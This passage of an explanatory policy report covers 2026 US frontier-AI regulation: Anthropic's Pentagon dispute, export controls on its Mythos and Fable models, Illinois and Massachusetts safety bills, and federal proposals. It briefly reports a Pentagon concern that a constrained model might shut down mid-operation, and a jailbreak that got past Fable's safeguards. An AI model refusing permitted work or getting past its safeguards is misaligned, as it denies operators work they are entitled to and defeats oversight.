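- In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March, calling them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. On 27 August she struck down one of the designations. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported her observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which hardly suggested a genuine fear of sabotage.
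- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September and rejected the claim of retaliation. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the appeals court's ruling allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its own systems. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

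In a March message to staff, which leaked, Amodei gave several reasons for the administration's hostility. One was that "we have supported AI regulation which is against their agenda". The others were that Anthropic had not donated to Trump or praised him, had spoken plainly about issues such as job losses, and had kept to its limits on military use. He later apologised for the message's tone. Kahn thought Amodei's explanation was probably right.

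The court rulings only partly support this explanation. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising the government's contracting position and for the company's views on AI safety, which is different from punishing it for endorsing SB 53. The immediate cause was the contract. OpenAI accepted the phrase "any lawful purpose" in its own Pentagon contract and avoided a similar fight. Resentment over state laws may have made officials less willing to compromise with Anthropic, but the main evidence for that is Amodei's opinion.

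### Mythos and the administration's change of view

In April 2026, while the lawsuits continued, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave access only to selected companies, including Apple, Google and several security firms. Three days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called finance leaders together to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media.

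Sacks left his White House post in March. Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took over dealings with Anthropic and met Amodei on 17 April, and both sides called the meeting "productive", according to Tom's Hardware. Trump then told CNBC that the company was "shaping up" (Fortune, 2026). By early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's designation, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

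Officials also considered rules they would have dismissed a few months earlier. The White House weighed an executive order giving the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's testing of medicines, according to GigaLaw's *Advances in AI Prompt White House to Reconsider Addressing Risks*. Critics feared the administration might use this power to block models it considered "woke" or to extract favours from companies. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described some of this worry as justified.

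Trump called off the signing of the stronger version on 21 May and issued a milder order on 2 June. It set up a voluntary programme in which developers would give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days early, so that officials could look for weaknesses in federal systems and critical infrastructure (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that officials who favoured rapid AI development were still in charge. Because the programme was voluntary, it required less of developers than SB 53 did.

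Still, the reversal weakens the charge of fear-mongering. Anthropic had warned since 2023 that models might soon pose serious hacking risks, and Trump's Treasury Secretary was now acting on such a risk. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's abilities by early May, so officials were not simply believing Anthropic's publicity. But this evidence supports Anthropic's warnings about cyberattacks much more than Clark's fear that AI systems would develop goals of their own.

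### The Commerce Department's order of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Fable 5, which was already on sale, was a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general customers. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying that it could not otherwise be sure of complying.

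Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters, which saw the letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed officials were reacting to a jailbreak, a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 independent security experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls.

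Amodei had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which Bessent called "a bad decision". An official told Politico that a company that says its product might destroy the world could hardly expect the government to stay out. The official had a point, since Anthropic had spent years asking the government to take these dangers seriously. But its general warnings did not establish whether this jailbreak was dangerous.

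The government relaxed the controls on Mythos on 26 June, after Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the original order and that the law did not require them to.

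This dispute was more directly connected to regulation than the one with the Pentagon. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same principle shaped the limits on executive power in its later draft bill. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reached a similar conclusion. The order probably rested on a 2018 export law that lets the Commerce Department impose licence requirements by private letter, as it had regularly done for chip sales to China. The article argued that unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules, its only option might be private orders to single companies, which left the public unable to judge the threat.

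Officials may have singled out Anthropic because of the Pentagon dispute, as some observers suspected, but the administration also intervened with OpenAI, a friendlier company. On 26 June OpenAI said it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic had received an order, although it had apparently refused a request first. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the administration's approach as volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance.

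### Sacks and Amodei in August 2026

In August, Sacks, who had kept roles on several government advisory committees, returned to his accusation of regulatory capture on the podcast he co-hosts. His guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Sacks called the idea "hubristic". An Anthropic executive called the story "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks noted that Amodei had not denied it himself.

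*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a long post on X in which Amodei answered the broader criticism. He said that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that slowed frontier developers and gave smaller competitors an advantage, and that many of its proposals exempted companies with low revenue or training costs. He wrote that whether regulation led to capture depended on what it contained. He also rejected the idea that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public distrusted AI. He thought a fairer criticism was that companies, including his own, had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

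Sacks replied that a federal agency for AI would be like the DMV, the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China's developers carried on. He said that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize". Kahn answered that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. He conceded that large chains probably find such rules easier to follow.

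Sacks's objection fitted Anthropic's requests better in August 2026 than it would have a year earlier. SB 53 does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Anthropic's June framework did not propose licences for developers either, but one of its options would let an agency restrict models already in use. The administration Sacks had served had just restricted Fable 5 in this way, without a new agency or a public explanation of the evidence.

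## State bills on liability and outside audits in Illinois and Massachusetts, 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were at odds over SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have shielded frontier developers from liability for the worst disasters their models might cause. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, had introduced it on 4 February. OpenAI actively supported the bill. Until then, according to PPC Land, it had mostly defended itself against restrictive state bills.

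### SB 3444 and liability for catastrophes

The shield covered "critical harms", which the bill defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Fortune (2026) reported that this definition included harms from a model helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Tolomia (2026) wrote in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that developers would be protected only if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published their safety and transparency reports.

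According to BillTrack50, a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The whole act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

OpenAI may have supported SB 3444 partly because it wanted states to follow a uniform standard. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reported that preference in the company's comments on a later bill. SB 3444 fitted it because the bill accepted European or federal arrangements in place of its own and gave way to federal law. OpenAI also had an obvious financial interest in limiting its liability.

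Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, speaking for the company, said that good transparency legislation should hold developers accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" was an exaggeration, since victims could still have sued over smaller harms, or over larger ones if the developer had been reckless. But for the larger harms, the shield would have removed liability for negligence (failing to take reasonable care), which is much easier to prove than recklessness (knowing of a serious danger and ignoring it).

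In 2024 Anthropic asked California to strengthen negligence law in SB 1047 so that developers would owe the public a duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophic misuse. That approach would give a different result from SB 3444 in the following hypothetical case. A developer publishes everything SB 3444 requires, but its framework calls for testing the model with only a handful of questions about nerve agents. The tests fail to reveal that the model will give working instructions, and terrorists use them to kill 200 people.

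Under Anthropic's 2024 proposal, a court would have considered the quality of the framework, and the developer could have shared liability with the terrorists. Under SB 3444, the victims' families would have had to show that the developer was reckless. A developer that had not looked hard for the danger could plausibly have claimed ignorance. The bill would therefore have weakened the incentive to test thoroughly, although the duty to publish would have exposed some careless plans to criticism.

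The damage threshold made this worse, because a negligent developer could have been liable for $900 million of property damage but protected from liability for $1.1 billion. The shield might have changed little after a disaster no developer could pay for, but it would also have applied to disasters costing a few billion dollars, which large developers could afford.

Opposing SB 3444 committed Anthropic to less than its 2024 proposal had, because the company only had to ask Illinois to leave existing liability alone, as California had done in SB 53. But Anthropic was also turning down protection for itself, since the bill covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, which would probably have included its own. A developer that expects to be more careful than its rivals may lose less by keeping liability, but it would still face lawsuits if something went wrong.

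Safety advocates opposed the bill too. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability. He told Wired that 90 percent of the people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). As Wisor described it, the poll question did not mention the bill's conditions, so the figure probably overstates opposition to SB 3444 itself.

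Wisor gave the bill a slim chance of passing. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed it in the Senate's committee on AI and social media, which it had reached on 18 February. Its committee deadline was 24 April, and what happened to it afterwards is unclear.

### SB 315 and the first mandatory audits

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on another Illinois bill, SB 315. The legislature passed it in May, with no votes against it in the House and five in the Senate, all from Republicans, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July as the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

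SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Employees who handle safety risks may also report concerns to the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline.

The main addition is a yearly audit in which an independent evaluator must check whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act also sets rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports.

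Under a transparency law, the attorney general can punish a developer for ignoring its framework but may never find out that it did. An auditor who can inspect the company's records is much more likely to find out.

An auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own plan cannot fail the developer for having a poor plan. Illinois has therefore made developers more likely to follow their plans, but has not required the plans to be stronger.

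Anthropic's support for SB 315, which included an audit requirement, went further than its endorsement of SB 53, which did not. The audit requirement had serious opponents in Illinois. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) described a "fierce tech lobby" against the bill that did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. It also said New York had removed a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after heavy industry influence.

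OpenAI could support both Illinois bills without contradiction, since SB 3444 limited lawsuits after a disaster and SB 315 was meant to improve compliance before one. But OpenAI's support for SB 315 makes Anthropic's less distinctive, because Anthropic's main competitor was willing to accept everything the law required.

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. A developer that first becomes large enough to be covered after that has 90 days before the requirement applies. Congress could override the law before anyone completes an audit.

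### Massachusetts and evaluations every four months

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate went further, voting to require developers to pay outsiders to assess the models themselves. The provision was part of a large economic development bill that did not address AI safety when it arrived from the House. Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI provisions. The Senate also adopted Senator Rush's amendment adding risk reports and outside evaluations, according to *Economic Development Bill*, a summary on state senator Will Brownsberger's website.

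Rush's amendment (Massachusetts Senate, *Senate No. 3224*, 2026) would require a large frontier developer to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering its public models and any significantly more capable ones it uses only internally. The public would learn more about unreleased models than it does under California's law, which keeps risk summaries for such models confidential. The report would also have to include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger.

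An independent evaluator would have to assess the models at least every 120 days, so a developer would face at least three evaluations a year as well as a yearly compliance audit. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report and access to the developer's most capable models. It would have to:

- assess each kind of catastrophic risk, taking the developer's safeguards into account;
- assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether this made other risks greater or harder to monitor;
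- judge whether the risk report was complete and rigorous, and whether its redactions were appropriate;
- state whether it disagreed with the developer's conclusions.

The evaluator would then publish its own report, with limited redactions, within 30 days of giving it to the developer. If the evaluator disagreed with a developer's claim that its model gave little help to weapons makers, the public would be able to read that in the report.

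Ryan reported that Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop a developer from building or releasing a model. But a published warning could matter in court after a disaster, because the developer would find it harder to claim that it had not known about the danger.

The weakest part of the amendment is its rule on financial independence. It requires that an evaluator not depend financially on the developer, but lets the developer choose the evaluator and pay it at market rates unless another source of funding exists. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a firm that specialises in evaluating them would probably depend on their repeat business. The developer could not make payment conditional on the result, but it could hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

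To limit this problem, the amendment would require the evaluator to tell the attorney general, before each job, about its funding and its other work for the developer. The attorney general would also explore a licensing system for evaluators and could publish ratings of their work. Random assignment of evaluators, which Anthropic had suggested in its June framework, would have been a better safeguard, but the amendment does not include it.

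### Anthropic's break with OpenAI and Google

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". It is unclear whether the company asked for changes to the text. OpenAI and Google opposed the proposal's evaluations. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* described Anthropic as at odds with other large technology firms.

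On 18 and 19 August, OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the committee negotiating the final bill, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. It later said it wanted the federal government to handle independent assessments, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarised The Information's reporting.

Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. The comparison conveys how much more work the evaluations would take, but it also shows why a compliance audit might not be enough, since a car with working lights can still have a dangerous engine.

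Fowler also said that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion". However, a developer could obey both laws by doing the extra evaluations that Massachusetts wanted, which would increase its burden.

OpenAI warned more specifically that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worried legislators. The amendment does not require an evaluation before each release, so any delay would be indirect. Staff might have to spend time answering evaluators' questions, or a company might choose to wait for a favourable report. With evaluations every four months, such delays could be a real problem for a company that releases models frequently.

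Google objected that no testing standards existed yet, so the results and compliance would be uncertain. Anthropic had made a similar argument against SB 1047 in 2024, when it said that nobody knew which precautions worked. The amendment's timetable supports Google's objection, because the evaluations could begin on 1 January 2027, while the attorney general would have up to a year after the act took effect to produce a plan that included standards for evaluators. The first evaluators might therefore have to work without official standards.

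However, the risk of bad standards is smaller under the Massachusetts bill than under the original version of SB 1047, which could have let the state fine a developer over an inadequate plan. In Massachusetts, an evaluator's mistaken judgement would be one published opinion, which the developer could answer. Several evaluators using different methods might also help establish which tests are reliable, although their reports would be harder to compare.

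Anthropic may have had less to change than some competitors because its Responsible Scaling Policy already provided for risk reports and outside review. This experience suggests the proposal is workable, but it also means Anthropic was supporting a law modelled on something close to its own practice. The law would still prevent Anthropic from abandoning that practice.

### The Massachusetts negotiations

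The House passed the economic development bill by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July, without any rules on frontier AI. The Senate replaced the House's text with its own on 24 July. According to the Massachusetts General Court's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026), the House rejected the replacement six days later, and both chambers appointed negotiators. Finegold is one of the six negotiators. Governor Maura Healey, who did not include the safeguards in her original proposal, would also have to accept them.

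In August, during the negotiations, House Speaker Ron Mariano received almost $10,000 in donations from Anthropic's staff, and Aaron Michlewitz, the lead House negotiator, received about $9,000, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). In October, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reported the larger total, which included gifts to other candidates and committees. The donations came from employees, not the company, and do not show that anyone changed position in return. But Mariano and Michlewitz had considerable influence over whether the House would accept the Senate's AI rules.

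The bill was still in negotiation in early December. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reported that the bill would die if the legislature did not pass a final version by 5 January 2027. Michlewitz said lawmakers might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation, but Michael Rodrigues, a Senate negotiator, was optimistic. Even if the economic development bill passes, the negotiators could leave out the evaluation requirement. If the bill passes with the requirement, Massachusetts will be an exception to CSIS's finding that the most demanding state proposals failed.

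### Other state bills

Anthropic took the stricter side on SB 3444 and the Massachusetts proposal, and supported the audits in SB 315. It chose to speak publicly on all three, but a company can also influence a bill by staying silent or asking for changes in private. Its earlier record, on SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act, was more mixed.

In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan have announced a joint proposal to set safety standards for independent assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*. Anthropic's position on the proposal is unclear.

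| Bill | Strongest requirement | Anthropic's position | Other developers' positions | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety and transparency reports, in return for a shield against liability for catastrophes | Opposed | OpenAI supported it | In a Senate committee in April; later progress unclear |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly outside audit of compliance | Supported | OpenAI supported it; much of the technology lobby opposed it | Signed on 6 July; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
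| Massachusetts economic development bill, Senate version | Outside evaluation of models at least every 120 days | Supported | OpenAI and Google opposed the evaluations | In negotiation between the chambers; expires after 5 January 2027 |

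## The June 2026 framework and the bills in Congress

On 10 June 2026, six weeks before the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations, Anthropic proposed a similar national requirement in its Advanced AI Framework. Frontier developers would have to open their models to independent evaluators, and a government agency would have power to act on the results. Anthropic also set out when it would accept federal preemption of state laws. Six days earlier, two members of the House had released their own proposal to combine federal AI rules with preemption.

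### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's framework would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and the spending test would cover well-funded companies that don't yet earn much from AI. An agency would review these criteria every year. Anthropic suggested eventually adding a test based on what models can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

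Developers would test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up or worsen the other three. The list leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which SB 53 includes in its definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic otherwise recommended that definition. Anthropic expected the list to change over time.

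Developers would publish a safety framework, certify every year that they were following it, and publish test results when they released a more capable model or weakened a model's safeguards. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months, covering any substantially riskier models they used only internally. The public version would have to give readers enough information to judge the danger roughly as someone with all the company's information would. The Massachusetts amendment later included a very similar test.

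Each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models, and then state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. Developers could protect trade secrets but generally could not stop an evaluator from publishing its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic also suggested paying evaluators from government money or a common industry fund so that they would not depend on the companies they judged.

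The security rules start from the idea that a model is not safe if someone can steal it. Developers would have to protect their whole development environment against outsiders and their own staff, attack their own defences regularly to find weaknesses, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness they found. (A second part of the framework concerns society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and replacing old software in critical infrastructure.)

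Anthropic offered legislators several designs for blocking power. In all of them, an agency would look for four violations:

- the developer had not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job well;
- the developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found that a model, with its safeguards, posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

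Under one optional limit, the agency could act only on these violations, not on its own view of the risk. If its experts thought a model was dangerous but the developer and a properly qualified evaluator did not, the agency could do nothing. This would protect companies from officials with a grudge, but it would make the choice of evaluator critical.

### Amodei's reasons for going beyond transparency

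A year earlier, Anthropic had asked only for a transparency standard, without independent evaluators or blocking power. Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay he published alongside the framework.

He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed laws would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Transparency rules would produce evidence that legislators could then use to write more precise laws. His other reason was that most policymakers saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and transparency had "felt like all that was possible".

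Amodei thought that Anthropic's Mythos model, with its skill at finding software flaws, showed "beyond doubt" that AI models had strategic consequences for whole countries. But Mythos is evidence about hacking, only one of the four risks in the framework. Amodei wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might come soon after. The case for regulating those risks now is that waiting for equally clear proof could mean waiting for a disaster, as SB 1047's supporters told Anthropic in 2024.

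Anthropic's earlier concern about bad rules still influenced the design. Legislators would name the risks, while developers and evaluators would work out how to measure them.

Amodei compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. He wrote that models should undergo technical testing and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fell short of high safety standards. This goes further than the framework. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the government has certified it, but under the framework a developer could release a model without approval, and the agency would step in if it found a violation. The framework also allows legislators to start with a "lighter-touch model" and strengthen it later. Amodei added that AI might one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and would then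 need stricter rules.

### The condition for preemption

In June 2025, Amodei was willing to let a national transparency standard override state laws. Under the new framework, Congress should preempt state law only if it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" Anthropic proposed on catastrophic risk.

Even then, Congress could displace state law only in the specific areas it chose to regulate, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, licensing evaluators, and closely related reporting. Those areas would cover most of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 do, so Anthropic was prepared to lose the main state laws it had supported. States would keep all their other laws, and Anthropic gave child safety and consumer protection laws as examples. Courts would resolve doubtful cases in the states' favour. Complying with the federal law would not protect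 a developer from state lawsuits, so a family whose relatives died in an attack could still sue the developer for negligence.

The condition is inexact because Anthropic offered several enforcement options, and it is hard to say which are "the strongest measures". A law that let an agency restrict a model directly would presumably qualify, but one that required the agency to win a lawsuit first might not, although Anthropic listed court enforcement as a reasonable safeguard.

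Anthropic's position also leaves a gap in timing, because the company would allow preemption once Congress "enacts" a strong law and did not say that the federal system had to be working first. It acknowledged that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. If preemption took effect when the president signed the law, states would lose their rules at least six months before the first evaluation was due.

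### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. They wanted comments on it before introducing a bill.

The draft would have required developers with revenue above $500 million a year to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations, Roll Call reported. It would also have given $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, and made it close to a regulator. The Center would have licensed private evaluators to judge whether each developer was doing enough about catastrophic risk. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*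 (2026), the evaluators would have audited developers twice a year.

In exchange, states would have lost for three years the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though they could still have regulated how people used AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national rules.

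When it released its framework, Anthropic asked for blocking power beyond "existing proposals in Congress" and said that Congress should not preempt state law with anything weaker than Anthropic's own proposal. Anthropic did not mention the draft by name, but the draft contained no such power, so by Anthropic's test it did not justify preemption.

### Whether the trade was worth making

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI gave the most detailed assessment of the draft. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but concluded that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged.

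Bullock liked the draft mainly because it would build expertise in the federal government. If AI becomes a serious security problem, only the federal government will have the staff and legal powers to deal with it, and those cannot be assembled in a few months. Federal officials could also write detailed rules. He gave the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety framework. California has no realistic way to demand a better one, whereas the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality. Illinois's audits have a similar weakness, since developers pay their own auditors and the state has no explicit power to write rules for them.

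Bullock objected to the breadth of the preemption. He expected courts to interpret the phrase "specifically regulating the development" by looking at what a law did in practice, whatever it claimed to regulate. Some readers thought the phrase covered only the three state frontier laws. Bullock cited a case in which the Supreme Court held that federal law on slaughterhouses overrode California's ban on selling certain pig meat, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, if a company could meet a state's child safety rules for chatbots only by retraining its model, a court might decide that the rules regulated development. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have displaced a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

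He was even more concerned that the override would block new state laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when he expected the risks to grow and stricter laws to become politically possible.

The draft's sponsors argued that it would set one clear national standard without "smothering American innovation", in Trahan's words. The draft also had more in its favour than the 2025 moratorium. Its preemption would have lasted three years instead of ten, and it would have left states free to regulate the use of AI and replaced the state laws it removed with real federal duties. Having no statute might also have been worse than having a flawed one. Eight days after the draft appeared, the Commerce Department used a private letter to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Bullock himself warned that the executive branch would keep improvising in this way if Congress did nothing.

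Others rejected the bargain altogether. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption "a generational mistake". A commission of House Democrats said the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Bullock thought this complaint was misguided because hardly anyone had introduced anything stronger.

Bullock had the stronger argument about how broad preemption should be. The reasons for national rules apply to frontier safety, but they don't justify overriding a Texas law on child abuse material. He said he would consider it "a very reasonable compromise" if Congress overrode only the state laws on catastrophic risk that it was replacing. Anthropic's condition followed the same principle, but the company wanted much stronger federal rules in return.

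### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, with several cosponsors from both parties. It dropped the June draft's sections on subjects such as education and the workforce but kept the rules for frontier developers.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the bill's three tiers. Anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish basic safety information and report incidents, regardless of revenue. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed independent evaluator, which could inspect its records at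 any time.

Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in Anthropic's framework. They would have to report any loss of control of a model, while Anthropic's framework would require a report only if the loss of control caused death or injury.

A new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the evaluators. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and explain how it would measure risk. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the Under Secretary to revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. The evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The risk of losing its licence for being too lenient might offset an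 evaluator's wish to please a paying client.

Evaluators would apply a less strict standard than the one in Anthropic's framework. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose an evaluator found that a model could greatly speed up medical research but also posed a significant risk of helping someone make a dangerous virus. The evaluator could approve the model if it thought the benefits were large enough. Under Anthropic's framework, the finding of significant risk alone would allow the agency to act.

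The bill would also create the blocking power that the June draft lacked. If an evaluator decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days under a provisional order or 90 days under a final one. The Secretary would need new findings to renew a final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

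The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now, even if the disaster might be years away. A court might well require that the disaster be about to happen.

This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might therefore have prevented a private order like the one against Fable 5, unless officials had given a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign military intelligence.

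| | Anthropic's framework | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Regular evaluations, with published reviews | Regular audits by licensed evaluators | Yearly audits, plus ongoing assessment of the largest developers by licensed evaluators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Blocking power | Several options, from lawsuits to direct orders | None | Temporary Commerce orders against imminent catastrophic risk |
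| State laws displaced | Only those in the areas Congress chose to regulate, and only under a federal law as strong as the framework | Any law "specifically regulating the development" of models | Duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| Length of preemption | Not specified | Three years | No expiry date in the sponsors' summary |

The preemption in the FRONTIER Act is close to the narrow version that Bullock recommended. States would keep their general laws, rules on the use of AI and protections for children, but they could not set their own requirements for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said this would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. The preemption would probably also rule out the Massachusetts evaluations that Anthropic supported that summer.

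Anthropic's public position on the FRONTIER Act is unclear. The bill probably fails Anthropic's own test, because it covers fewer models than the company's framework, limits its blocking power to imminent risks, and lacks the framework's general security programme. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time. The bill is stricter than the framework in a few respects, such as incident reporting and the power to stop internal use. If Anthropic insisted on all of its strongest measures, it would have to oppose preemption even under a law that was tougher overall.

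### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology listed the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", apparently a safety condition for selling to the government. Such a gate would give developers a commercial reason to comply, but would not by itself stop them from selling a dangerous model to other customers. The institute did not list blocking power among the main requirements.

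The institute mainly criticized the blueprint for listing duties without recognizing that they had to be carried out in order, because the evaluations and audits relied on methods nobody had developed yet. Anthropic's framework has the same problem to some extent, though it suggests setting standards for evaluators, funding them and possibly licensing them.

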